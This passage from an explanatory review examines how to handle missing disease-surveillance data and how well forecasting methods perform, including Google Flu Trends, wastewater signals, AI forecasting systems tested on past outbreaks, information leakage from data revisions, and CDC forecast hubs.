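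Filling gaps with the mean works poorly because it gives a small health post the average of all facilities, including hospitals. Dropping facilities with long gaps was the most common approach in published studies that explained how they handled gaps, but it removes the least reliable facilities, which probably differ from the rest in other ways too. Three-quarters of studies did not explain how they handled gaps.

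Removing two of the 46 months, or deleting reports in consecutive runs, noticeably changed the results of the two machine-learning methods, k-nearest neighbours and random forest. K-nearest neighbours had the smallest average bias in the individual filled values but gave the worst estimate of the pandemic's effect when many values were missing, so a method that fills gaps accurately on average can still distort the trend.

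Real gaps may be harder to fill than those in the experiment. Feng and colleagues used the facilities that reported most reliably in the country, and total outpatient visits change more smoothly than cholera or measles cases. The experiment's gaps also depended on features an analyst can see, such as province and season, not on how many patients a clinic had that month.

That difference matters in an outbreak. Suppose a district has 100 clinics that normally see 10 cases each, and an outbreak raises the number to 60 each at 20 of them, for a true total of 2,000. If 20 clinics chosen at random fail to report, the other 80 will average about 20 cases, and filling the gaps with that average gives about 2,000. If the 20 clinics in the outbreak area fail to report, the others average 10, and the estimate is 1,000. Using each missing clinic's own past figures also gives 1,000, because those figures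 come from before the outbreak. Reporting completeness is 80% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

*Missing data analysis and imputation via latent Gaussian Markov random fields* (2019) tested an imputation model on data about sudden infant deaths in North Carolina. The researchers deleted 5% to 50% of values, either at random or mainly in counties with high values, and the model gave similar estimates in both cases. But the deleted values came from a background variable, the share of births that were non-white, and the researchers knew how the gaps arose, which a ministry does not know about its own data. When a gap depends on the missing number itself, Feng and colleagues recommend collecting the data again instead of imputing it.

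Analysts also have to decide how often a clinic must have reported for imputation to be safe, and they choose very different limits. *Quantifying the indirect impact of COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of health services in Kenya, filled gaps for any facility that had reported in more than 30% of months. *Concordance of coverage estimates from routine and survey data*, on measles vaccination in western Kenya, required about 70%. Most of the facilities below that limit had given fewer than ten doses of either vaccine in the whole period, so leaving them out hardly changes a vaccination total. Excluding such facilities could matter much more for detecting an outbreak, which may start near a small, remote clinic.

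A clinic that has never reported has no past figures from which to estimate its missing data. *Routine data for malaria morbidity estimation in Africa* points out that a ministry needs a complete list of facilities to account for these clinics.

Another option is to leave the gap unfilled and account for it in the model. *Malaria Risk Mapping Using Routine Health System Incidence Data in Zambia* (2021) defines an area around each clinic from which its patients come, and these areas overlap. When a clinic sends no report, the model leaves out the area that only this clinic serves and assumes that a smaller share of cases is reported in the areas it shares with neighbouring clinics. This prevents a missing report from looking like an absence of malaria. The method assumes that patients still go to the clinic that didn't report. If that clinic has closed and they go to a neighbouring one instead,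 the extra cases there could look like an outbreak.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, the best-known attempt to replace slow official data, used search queries to estimate how many Americans were visiting a doctor with influenza-like illness. The CDC publishes this figure from clinic reports, usually about two weeks late, while Google could count searches almost immediately.

Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 CDC data points on influenza and looked for the best matches. With so many candidates, some unrelated terms match by chance. The engineers removed some of these by hand, including searches about high-school basketball, a winter sport. The first version of Google Flu Trends still partly detected winter rather than influenza, and it missed the 2009 influenza pandemic, which spread outside the usual season.

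Google updated its flu model in 2009, but *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. At one point in the 2012–13 season, the estimates were more than double the CDC's figure.

Lazer and colleagues found that a simple model using only older CDC data and the time of year had an average error 36% smaller than Google's. Even three-week-old CDC data gave a better estimate of current influenza than Google did, because the level of illness changes fairly slowly and follows a similar seasonal pattern every year. Google's errors were also predictable, since an overestimate one week was usually followed by another the next. Earlier CDC reports could have corrected these errors, but Google's engineers had chosen not to include the reports in the model. A model that combined the searches with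 the CDC data had an average error 52% smaller than Google's and 25% smaller than the simple model's.

Lazer and colleagues think changes to Google's search engine are a likelier cause of the overestimates than news coverage. News coverage may have led healthy people to search for influenza, but this can't explain two years of overestimates. In 2011 Google began to suggest additional searches, and in early 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as fever. Both changes could produce more influenza searches without more influenza. Nobody outside the company could check, because Google never published the 45 terms it used. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, a follow-up on the 2013–14 season, repeats both criticisms.

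Other online data have similar strengths and weaknesses. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) cites a study in which using tweets about influenza cut the error of one-week forecasts by roughly 30%. It also warns that social-media users do not represent the population as a whole and that misinformation can distort the signal.

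### What extra signals added to COVID-19 forecasts

McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, tested five signals in 306 American hospital regions from June to December 2020. Three came from medical insurance claims, one from an online survey that asked people whether they knew anyone ill nearby, and one from Google searches about loss of smell or taste. They started with a simple model that forecast cases from the current count and those one and two weeks earlier, then added one signal at a time.

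Four of the five signals modestly improved the case forecasts, and the fifth, one of the insurance signals, made almost no difference. The best models' weighted interval score (WIS) was only about 20% lower than the score of a baseline that repeated the latest figure, and about 10% lower for forecasts three weeks ahead. When the researchers replaced the signals with random noise, the gains disappeared, so the signals contained real information.

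The signals helped most when cases were flat or falling. When cases were rising, two of the insurance signals tended to make the forecasts worse, and only the Google searches improved them on average. This may overstate the benefit of the searches, because Google published the search data at least a week late in 2020, but McDonald and colleagues treated them as available immediately, arguing that the delay was avoidable. For the other signals, they used the data vintage from each forecast date. Using final data for everything made the models look up to 10% better and changed their ranking.

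The search data were also missing for about two-thirds of the regions, because Google protects privacy by withholding figures when few people search. McDonald and colleagues filled these gaps with zeros, which was reasonable because a missing value meant few searches. A missing clinic report is harder to interpret, since it can mean anything from the clinic having no patients to it having too many.

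Every model in the study also used past case counts, so the results show how much the signals add to official data but not how well they would work without it.

### Wastewater

People infected with the COVID-19 virus shed it in their faeces whether or not they take a test, so laboratories can measure the level of virus in wastewater. The measurements are noisy because rain dilutes the wastewater and people shed different amounts of virus. But they don't depend on who visits a clinic, which makes wastewater the most plausible substitute for missing reports.

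In Germany, virus levels in wastewater had a correlation of 0.86 with COVID-19 hospitalisations eight days later. *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany* (Radermacher, Thiel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether wastewater data improved forecasts of hospitalisations seven days ahead. The table shows the forecasts' average percentage error in 68 test weeks between mid-2022 and the end of 2023.

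| Model | Hospital data only | Hospital data and wastewater | Wastewater only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 4.8% | 5.4% | not tested |
| Random forest | 8.5% | 6.6% | 6.7% |
| Gradient boosting | 8.7% | 7.3% | 7.2% |

Wastewater data seemed to help the two models based on decision trees, but the differences were within the margin of error, and the simple ARIMA model did best without it. A high correlation doesn't guarantee a better forecast, because the hospital data may already contain the same information.

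The wastewater-only models, a direct test of substitution, did about as well as the other tree-based models, so they could be useful where recent hospital figures are delayed. But they still learned the relationship between virus levels and hospitalisations from earlier hospital figures, and that relationship changed. Hospitalisations peaked in September 2022 and wastewater levels in December 2023. Radermacher and colleagues suggest that new variants, immunity and changes in hospital reporting could all have contributed. A model that had stopped receiving hospital data in 2022 could not have adjusted to the change.

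Tests in Virginia from 2021 to 2023 were more favourable. *EpiFlow* smooths the wastewater data and refits its model every week, so the relationship between virus levels and hospital admissions can change. During surges, the 95% intervals of its four-week forecasts contained 66% of the outcomes, compared with 43% for an ARIMA model that used only hospital data, both far short of the intended 95%. In simulations where wastewater results arrived one or two weeks late, the forecasts got worse but still beat ARIMA.

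How a model uses the wastewater data seems to matter as much as having them. Another model in the same study used the same smoothed data but did no better than ARIMA in surges and much worse in flat periods, with 32% coverage against ARIMA's 64%. Comparing the successful model with ARIMA also doesn't isolate the value of wastewater data, because the two models differed in structure as well as data. Virus levels usually rose one or two weeks before admissions during surges, but at other times the relationship weakened or reversed.

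Wastewater may be most useful where the official data have got worse. In New York State, reported cases predicted hospital admissions well in 2020 but less well after home testing spread in August 2021, and adding wastewater improved the forecasts (*Wastewater surveillance provides 10-days forecasting of COVID-19 hospitalizations*). Wastewater trends were a weak alarm, with a sensitivity of 56% for trends in admissions and a positive predictive value of 58% for changes of at least 10%. Correlations between wastewater and admissions ranged from 0.19 to 0.73 across laboratories. *Machine learning-enabled wastewater-based surveillance for emerging pathogen detection and monitoring*, a review, describes a study in which wastewater and environmental data improved on a naive baseline by 21% at one site and hardly at all at the other.

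Researchers at the University of Michigan used wastewater to estimate how many COVID-19 cases went unrecorded. The university required tests until about May 2022, so its case counts up to then were probably close to complete. Szeto, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community‐level wastewater surveillance with machine learning methods*, trained a regression model on that period to predict daily cases from the virus in campus sewage, and applied it to the following year. The model predicted more cases than the university hospital recorded on 277 days and fewer on 20. On average, about 47% of the predicted cases were missing from the records.

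The 47% figure depends on the model being right, and no complete count exists from the later period to check it against. If a new variant made people shed more virus, the model would predict too many cases, and the excess would look exactly like underreporting. Even in the training period, the model explained only 42.5% of the variation in daily cases. Its predictions were also too smooth to follow sharp spikes, such as those after football games and at the start of term, which an early-warning system most needs to catch.

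Szeto and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on accurate case counts up to May 2022. A country that has never had a period of near-complete testing has nothing comparable to train on. Many places also lack sewers, so their wastewater can't be sampled this way.

### Mobility and climate data

Data on people's movements can show where an infection might spread next. *Epidemic forecasting based on mobility patterns* used such data in Chicago to identify linked COVID-19 hotspots, but then forecast each hotspot from its infection counts. Without those counts, the mobility data would show where people travelled but not how many of them were infected.

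Climate data are available almost everywhere, including places with few clinics, and are particularly relevant to diseases spread by mosquitoes. *Advances in mosquito-borne disease surveillance using machine learning* (Geffroy, Bogado Machuca and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 studies published between 2010 and 2024, of which 77% used climate data, 10% mobility data and 7% internet data. Disease data were used in 84%, so climate data usually supplemented case counts. Rainfall and temperature show when conditions suit mosquitoes, but a warm, wet month produces no dengue epidemic if the virus is absent or most people are immune.

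The review gives little reason to trust these models where case reports are missing. In 23% of the 81 studies, the researchers did not validate their model or did not explain how they had done so. Only 16% used cross-validation that keeps the data in time order, which guards against information leakage. None validated its model on external data, which a country with poor records would need to do before using a model from a country with good ones.

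## Tests of AI models on past outbreaks

Researchers usually test a forecasting model on an epidemic that is already over. They choose a date during the epidemic, give the model the data up to that date and have it forecast the following weeks. Then they score the forecast against what happened, move the date forward and repeat. A computer can replay a season quickly for dozens of models and many countries, whereas a live test takes as long as the season does. Much of the evidence on newer AI models therefore comes from these retrospective tests.

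A test on a past outbreak is fair only if the model has no information from after the forecast date. Keeping the data in time order does not ensure this, because officials may have corrected earlier figures after that date, and developers may have trained a language model on text that describes the outbreak.

### How later corrections help a model

Suppose a state reports 60 hospital admissions for the latest week. Late reports raise that figure to 90, and the following week has 95. Two forecasters use the same rule, which takes the latest count as the median and adds an 80% interval extending 20 admissions on either side. One forecasts live during the season, while the other applies the rule to the same season a year later, using the corrected data.

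| Forecaster | Latest count available | 80% interval | Weighted interval score (WIS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 60 | 40 to 80 | 24.3 |
| Replay | 90 | 70 to 110 | 4.3 |

The replay on final data seems more than five times as good as the live forecast, although the method is identical. A live team can estimate the missing reports (nowcasting), but it can't know the correction in advance. Final data made the models that McDonald and colleagues tested look better than they would have in live use for the same reason.

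The bias matters most when researchers compare a new model run on corrected data with forecasts that other teams submitted live, because only the new model benefits from the corrections. Forecast hubs make this comparison easy because they archive every submission.

### A language model that writes forecasting programs

The most prominent comparison of this kind comes from Google. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva et al., 2025) describes Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a system in which a language model writes a program and then repeatedly improves it. *Nature* published the study on 19 May 2026, according to Google's announcement, *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026).

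In ERA, a language model writes the forecasting program instead of predicting the epidemic directly. A user supplies a task, data and a way to score the result. The model writes Python code, and the system runs and scores it. The model then receives the code with its score and writes a new version.

A procedure called tree search decides which program to rewrite next. It ranks all the programs written so far by score and gives each one a bonus:

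bonus = √N / (T × (1 + V))

T is the number of programs so far, V is one plus the number of programs descended from the one being scored, and N is the sum of V over all programs. The system rewrites the program whose rank score plus bonus is highest. The bonus is larger for programs with few descendants, so the search can return to an earlier idea when its current one stops improving. Aygün and colleagues tried five language models on an influenza forecasting task, and with each one the search had a lower error than the best of many independent attempts.

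Their main epidemic test used the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the CDC coordinates. Every week, teams forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. The hub combines these forecasts into an ensemble, which single models have rarely beaten.

Aygün and colleagues replayed the 2024/25 season in 14 runs of ERA, moving forward two weeks each time. Each run produced 2,000 programs, scored them on forecasts from six consecutive weeks and used the best one to forecast from the next three. The programs had only past admissions, going back to August 2020, and the population of each state.

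The researchers replaced missing admissions figures with zeros, so the data from the months in 2024 when hospitals did not have to report may contain false zeros.

Over the season, ERA's forecasts had an average WIS of 25.9, 11% better than the CDC ensemble's 29.1. They also had lower error than the ensemble in most states.

In a second experiment, Aygün and colleagues gave ERA short public descriptions of eight models from the hub. ERA's versions beat six of the originals, and the other two had used outside data that ERA lacked. The researchers then had ERA combine the models in pairs, and 11 of the 26 hybrids did better than both of the models they came from. Counting further ideas from two other Google AI tools, 14 strategies beat the CDC ensemble.

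This second result rests on forecasts from only three dates, 5, 12 and 19 April 2025, when admissions were low. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Aygün and colleagues report an average WIS of 11.63 for the best hybrid and 12.85 for the ensemble. ERA's season-long entry scored 14.39, 12% worse than the ensemble. The researchers told the journal's referees that they had chosen the dates blindly and that the entry happened to do badly then.

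With at least 34 strategies tested on three dates, some will beat the ensemble by luck. But luck is unlikely to explain everything, because the best hybrid had also ranked second over the previous six weeks. It combined a model that tracks the reproduction number with one based on seasonal averages.

### The re-analysis of Google's result

ERA's forecasts for the entire season used the admissions data as they stood on 1 May 2025. A forecast dated December 2024 therefore started from figures that included every correction made over the following months, while the teams in the hub had only the figures published that week. Aygün and colleagues mention in their methods that they were "ignoring potential differences in data available at the date of forecast".

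The journal's referees did not bring it up, according to the *Peer Review File* (2026). One did ask whether ERA had been lucky, since a low, flat forecast can score very well when there is little COVID-19. Aygün and colleagues replied with plots of the forecasts, and concluded from them in the supplement that the gains were not "statistical artifacts".

Bracher and Funk (2026) disagree in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*. They noticed that the ensemble's forecasts in some of the plots, particularly those for Washington DC and Puerto Rico, did not line up with the admissions just before them. That would happen if the ensemble had started from different figures. Aygün and colleagues supplied the forecasts at their request.

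Bracher and Funk then grouped the 1,430 combinations of state and week by how much officials later revised the last figure available on the forecast date. For each group, they divided ERA's average WIS by the ensemble's, so a ratio below 1 means ERA did better.

| Later change to the last available figure | Share of state-weeks | ERA's WIS divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
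| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

ERA did 31% better than the ensemble where the latest admissions figure was later revised by more than 25%, and no better where it was revised by 1% or less. The pattern is similar when revisions are measured in number of admissions. The ratio of ERA's score to the ensemble's (lower is better) was 1.01 for revisions of at most one admission and 0.81 for revisions of more than 25.

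The nine state-weeks with the biggest revisions account for 20% of the total difference between ERA and the ensemble. In those nine, the ensemble followed the faulty live figures and had an average WIS of 189, against 88 for ERA. Forecasts dated 28 December 2024 account for 28% of the total difference, and reporting is especially unreliable around the holidays.

Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains almost all of the gain. Their evidence is strong but indirect, because they compared existing forecasts instead of rerunning ERA on the original data vintages. Weeks with large revisions may also be harder to forecast for other reasons. ERA's 5% to 10% lead in the middle groups could come from corrections of that size or from a small real advantage. The equal scores in the first group count against a real advantage, and rerunning ERA on the vintages would settle the question.

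The published dates suggest there may have been another, smaller leak, which Bracher and Funk do not discuss. The first run of ERA selected a program based on its scores for forecasts dated 5 October to 9 November 2024, then used it to forecast from 16 November. But a forecast dated 9 November covers the weeks up to 30 November. If Aygün and colleagues scored all of those weeks, ERA selected the program partly for its accuracy in weeks that the program was then used to forecast.

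The re-analysis does not show that ERA is a poor method. Bracher and Funk call it impressive that the system matched the ensemble, and they accept that a substantially revised version did well in live forecasting in 2025/26. Their re-analysis covers only the season-long entry, but the 14 strategies from April 2025 used the same corrected data, so their lead over the ensemble is also in doubt. Bracher and Funk said they would link to any reply from Aygün and colleagues, but the August 2026 version of their paper has no such link.

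### Models trained on accounts of the outbreak

Data vintages solve the problem of later corrections, but they don't help if a language model learned about the outbreak during training. For example, a model trained on text describing the steep rise in COVID-19 cases in January 2021 could forecast that wave better than any model that has only the counts, even if it can't reproduce the daily figures. It would not have this advantage in a new epidemic.

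Removing the country and dates from the question may not hide which outbreak it is about, since a model might recognise a well-known curve from its shape. A model that remembers nothing from after the forecast date might still find a later bulletin or a news story about the peak if it can search the web, unless the researchers block everything published after that date.

A language model that only writes code, as in ERA, has fewer ways to use such knowledge, but it could still write a program that builds in a winter peak in a particular week. Aygün and colleagues addressed this kind of leakage for another of their tests, on GIFT-Eval, a general benchmark for time-series forecasting. In the *Peer Review File*, they declined to repeat that test with a newer Gemini model because its developers might have trained it on the benchmark's data or on published solutions. They said that they could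 rule this out for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model they had used, but they gave this assurance only for GIFT-Eval, not for the COVID-19 season.

The same concern applies to their comparison of language models on influenza. ERA's best program had a WIS of 93.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72.7 with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer model may write better code. It may also have been trained on text about the influenza seasons in the test, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

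Time-series foundation models learn from numbers instead of text, but their training data can also overlap with test data. In August 2025, GIFT-Eval's organisers changed their definition of a "zero-shot" model, one with no training on the task, because test data had leaked into a large collection of time series that developers used for training.

### Foundation models on forty epidemics

*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two foundation models with 13 other methods on past epidemics. Its 40 datasets cover eight diseases, including COVID-19 and measles in the United States from 1940 to 1979, each with between 60 and 2,088 time points. The longest forecasts run 30 days ahead for daily data, 12 weeks for weekly data and two years for monthly data.

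The main measure is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a model's average error by the error of a simple forecast on the earlier data. Lower is better. The two foundation models, TimesFM from Google and Chronos-2 from Amazon, had the lowest typical errors at all three forecast lengths. TimesFM had the best average rank on the longest forecasts (2.2 out of 15), and Chronos-2 had the best on the shorter ones. The difference between the two was not statistically significant.

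Simpler machine-learning methods, such as random forests, came close to foundation models on short forecasts but fell behind on longer ones. Foundation models did best on airborne diseases, whose counts tend to follow more regular patterns. The simpler methods did better on mosquito-borne diseases and sometimes on short series with many zeros. A health ministry with three years of dengue counts therefore has less reason to choose a foundation model than one with ten years of influenza counts.

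The comparison was easier on the foundation models than a ministry's own test might be:

- The only purely statistical method was a baseline that repeats the last value. Nineteen of the 40 datasets are daily COVID-19 counts, which often dip at weekends, so a baseline that starts from a Sunday can be wrong all week. Repeating the same weekday from the week before would have been a harder baseline to beat.
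- Panja and colleagues did not include ARIMA, which beat the methods based on decision trees in the German hospital forecasts.
- They ran the other models on default settings, and acknowledge that tuning could improve them.

All of the data were public, some of them for years before developers trained the foundation models. In the main text of their paper, Panja and colleagues describe no check for overlap with the foundation models' training data. They also don't mention data vintages, so the models probably worked from corrected counts. Using corrected counts matters less for ranking the models than it did for ERA, because all 15 had the same data, but it makes every model's error look smaller than it would be in live use.

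The benchmark also scores single-number predictions, not ranges, so it does not test whether a model's stated uncertainty is reliable. None of the 40 datasets comes from an African country, so the results give little evidence of how foundation models would perform on the incomplete records of a country such as Ghana.

### An agent tested on past data

*EpiGuard* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that automates the forecaster's work. It collects official disease reports, chooses a method of analysis, assigns a risk level and writes a report. It covers more than 50 diseases. After a successful task, it saves the steps it took for reuse.

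If EpiGuard finds enough past counts, it tests more than 30 forecasting models on the four most recent weeks and uses the one with the smallest error. If it finds few or none, it makes no numerical forecast, and the language model sets the risk level from official reports and any available counts.

Wei and colleagues tested four-week forecasts on five Chinese series of the share of tests positive for various respiratory infections and ten American series of case counts. They trained the models on the first 60% of each series, used the next 20% for validation and scored the last 20%. EpiGuard's error was on average 9.7% lower than that of the best competing system on the Chinese data and 14.0% lower on the American data. The table also includes two foundation models that Wei and colleagues tested separately, using each one alone for every forecast. RMSE, the root mean squared error, gives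 extra weight to large misses.

| Method | China, MASE | China, RMSE | US, MASE | US, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EpiGuard | 1.38 | 1.42 | 0.90 | 30.45 |
| Toto 2.0 every time | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.94 | 30.51 |
| Moirai 2.0 every time | 1.62 | 1.80 | 0.92 | 29.72 |
| Language-model agent (DeepSeek V4 Flash) | 1.54 | 1.56 | 1.26 | 36.90 |

Individual foundation models beat EpiGuard on three of the four measures, with Toto 2.0 ahead on both Chinese ones and Moirai 2.0 on the American RMSE. Always using Toto would have worked about as well as having the agent choose models each time. Wei and colleagues argue that the agent's choice is valuable because the best model differs between countries, which is reasonable since nobody knows in advance which model will do best. But four weeks of past data are probably too few to identify the best of 30 models reliably.

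The American data have the same weakness as those in the ERA study. The CDC revises its provisional weekly counts, and Wei and colleagues do not mention using the counts as they stood on each forecast date. This especially matters for their main example of early warning, an outbreak of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal illness caused by a parasite. EpiGuard's forecast rose before the official outbreak notice, while the competing forecasts stayed almost flat. If the counts from before the notice included cases that clinics reported only later, the rise may not have been visible to officials at the time. One outbreak also cannot show how often the system would raise a false alarm.

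EpiGuard's published rule for setting risk levels could produce frequent false alarms. It rates a disease "critical" if the latest figure is in the top 10% of past values or if the forecast exceeds the past maximum. In a series with no long-term trend, the first condition alone holds about one week in ten, so a country monitoring 50 such diseases would get about five critical ratings a week even when nothing unusual was happening.

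Rare diseases are a greater problem. Wei and colleagues report that Oklahoma went 74 weeks without a measles case. If more than 90% of past weeks had no cases, the 90th percentile is zero, and another week with no cases meets the condition for "critical". The software may treat zeros separately, but the published formula does not. Wei and colleagues scored the forecasts but not the risk levels, so the test does not show what share of the warnings would have been correct.

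They also did not score the risk levels that the language model sets when past counts are scarce. Countries with incomplete records would depend most on that part of the system, which is also where leakage from training text would be hardest to rule out in a test on past outbreaks.

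## Forecasts submitted before the outcome is known

In a forecast hub, teams submit forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, so neither later corrections to the data nor training text about the outbreak can help them. The CDC started its influenza hub, now called FluSight, in the 2013/14 season. According to the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, many influenza models existed by then, but their developers mostly published results months or years after the season, on different targets and with different error measures. Officials could not compare the models during a season.

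### How a hub runs

Each week, the health agency publishes its latest counts, and each team runs its model and uploads a file in a common format before a deadline. One line of the file might give a 90% probability that Ohio will report at most 400 hospital admissions in a given week. For COVID-19 cases, the US hub asked for seven such lines for every place and week, at probabilities from 2.5% to 97.5%. The organisers archive the files and combine the forecasts into an ensemble, which the CDC can publish the same week. Once the real count arrives, anyone can score the forecasts against it and compare them with a baseline.

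According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020, and it had collected over 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022.

Besides preventing leakage, a hub keeps a record of failed forecasts. A researcher who replays an old season can try 20 versions of a model and publish the best one, but a team in a hub is expected to commit to a forecast each week, even when a holiday has disrupted the data. Teams can still skip weeks they expect to be hard, so evaluators exclude teams that submit too rarely and compare models on the forecasts they have in common.

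Hubs provide weaker evidence than replays about why a model did well. Teams join, leave and change their methods during the season, and nobody reruns a forecast with one component removed. One of the best COVID-19 case models combined three machine-learning models using weights that its team chose by hand every week. The evaluators could not tell whether the models, the data or the weights explained its accuracy.

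### COVID-19 deaths

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored forecasts of weekly deaths submitted between late April 2020 and late October 2021. The forecasts cover the 50 US states, four other jurisdictions and the country as a whole, one to four weeks ahead. The baseline forecast is the latest weekly count. The table shows six of the 28 models, scored on the 50 states. For the first two measures, lower is better and the baseline is 1.

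| Model | Relative weighted interval score (WIS) | Relative error of the central estimate | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 0.66 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 0.67 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 0.70 | 86% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% |
| Covid19Sim-Simulator | 1.02 | 0.85 | 34% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 2.74 | 87% |

The hub ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline, and 17 other models also beat the baseline. Covid19Sim-Simulator's central estimates were 15% better than the baseline's, but its forecasts were overconfident. Its 95% intervals contained only about a third of the outcomes, so its overall score was slightly worse than the baseline's.

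The ensemble came first overall because its forecasts were rarely bad, although it gave the single best forecast less often than any other model. It ranked in the top half of models more than 75% of the time and was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. Its lead over the baseline was largest in places such as New York and New Jersey (a relative weighted interval score of 0.4) and smallest in Vermont, Guam and the US Virgin Islands (0.9).

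Forecasts for four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than those for one week ahead. The baseline's error grew even faster, so 19 models beat it at four weeks but only 11 at one week. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week, mainly because the teams gave too little weight to the possibility that deaths would rise again.

The ensemble's 90% coverage is an average over quiet and turbulent weeks. During selected waves in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained at least 95%, but only because they were very wide. In all these waves, forecasts were generally too low while deaths were rising and too high while deaths were falling.

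### Why case forecasts failed

Reported deaths follow reported cases by weeks, so when cases rise, deaths will probably rise too. Routine surveillance has no similar early signal for cases. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts from July 2020 to December 2021 in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. Models from only seven teams beat the baseline at the state level, and models from 11 teams beat it for the country as a whole.

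In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the hub ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes in the states and territories, even one week ahead. Coverage fell sharply again as the Delta and Omicron waves grew. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, most places reported counts outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

Lopez and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts predicted the right direction. They counted a forecast as predicting an increase if it gave at least a 75% chance of cases rising above the latest count. Teams made such forecasts most often for weeks when the epidemic was peaking, just as the rise was ending. The baseline, which always predicts a flat line, beat most teams while cases were rising or falling because its range of predictions was wider.

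Data revisions don't seem to explain the failure, since the results barely changed when Lopez and colleagues left out the weeks with revised counts. Forecasts were also worse for small counties than for large ones, probably because chance matters more when there are few cases. This is a problem for local officials, who have the most use for local forecasts.

One model, LNQ-ens1, outperformed the hub ensemble on most measures and had nearly the right coverage in both rising and falling phases. But its team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so it has no forecasts for two of the three periods in which the other models did worst.

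### Why ensembles win and still miss turning points

The hub's case ensemble took the median of all the models' forecasts at each probability level. If the upper ends of five models' ranges were 300, 320, 350, 400 and 2,000 cases, the ensemble used 350, so the extreme forecast did not distort the result.

Combining forecasts also offsets errors in opposite directions. Suppose two models forecast 130 and 180 cases and 150 occur. Their errors are 20 and 30, but their average, 155, is off by 5. Averaging gives no such benefit when every model errs in the same direction. If 300 cases occur instead, the errors are 170 and 120, and the average is off by 145, the mean of the two.

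Averaging models reduces error less when the models share some of their errors. If ten models have errors with a standard deviation of 10 cases and the errors are independent, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 3.2. If the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.5, it is 7.4, and adding more models with the same correlation cannot bring it below about 7.1. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) analyses such correlations among COVID-19 models and argues for building ensembles from models that differ from one another, even though hubs usually reward each model for its own accuracy.

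The COVID-19 models had similar inputs and assumptions. Of the 28 death models, 24 used reported cases as an input, and only seven assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change over the forecast period. Three of the 26 case models assumed such a change. Just before a turning point, nearly all of the models therefore extrapolate from the same counts, which may fit both a peak and continued growth, as Castro and colleagues showed for Spain.

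The hub's method of combining intervals can also make an ensemble's interval too narrow. Suppose three models give 80% intervals of 80 to 120, 180 to 220 and 280 to 320 cases. Taking the median of the lower ends and of the upper ends gives 180 to 220. This interval is 40 cases wide, the same as each model's, even though the models disagree by hundreds of cases.

The hub's weighted ensemble favored models with a good record but did not forecast cases better than the simple median. Lopez and colleagues suggest that the record was too short and that teams took part too irregularly. A model's past accuracy is also a poor guide if it comes from a different phase of the epidemic.

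Cramer and colleagues warn against judging models only on the weeks around turning points, because a model that predicted a surge every week would then look excellent. Its false alarms would all fall in weeks that nobody scored. The same problem arises for systems that forecast the turning points themselves. *A Prospective Real-time Early Warning System to Anticipate Onsets and Peaks* (Garrido Garcia, Clemente and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, built from Google searches and surveillance data for American states. Evaluations of these systems have to count the predicted peaks that never come.

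### Influenza in the United States and Europe

FluSight has run every season since 2013/14 except 2020/21, when the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the respiratory season. At first, its teams forecast influenza-like illness, meaning doctor visits for fever and similar symptoms. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* describes weekly forecasts, made from autumn to mid-May, of the season's timing and intensity and of illness levels in the weeks immediately ahead. After the pandemic, the target changed to laboratory-confirmed hospital admissions. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) covers the first two seasons with the new target.

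According to *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, the FluSight ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. Statistical models generally beat transmission models and machine learning at forecasting influenza-like illness, but no type of model was consistently better at forecasting hospital admissions. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate, which may be because teams improve with practice or because weaker teams drop out.

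The influenza ensemble has the same weakness as the COVID-19 one. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) warns that the ensemble may not reliably predict rapid changes, and that its accuracy had already fallen during such changes that season. The ensemble combined 37 forecasts from 29 groups, and its national forecast for the week ending 28 February was between 4,100 and 24,000 admissions. That range may accurately reflect the uncertainty, but it is so wide that hospitals would find it hard to use for planning staffing.

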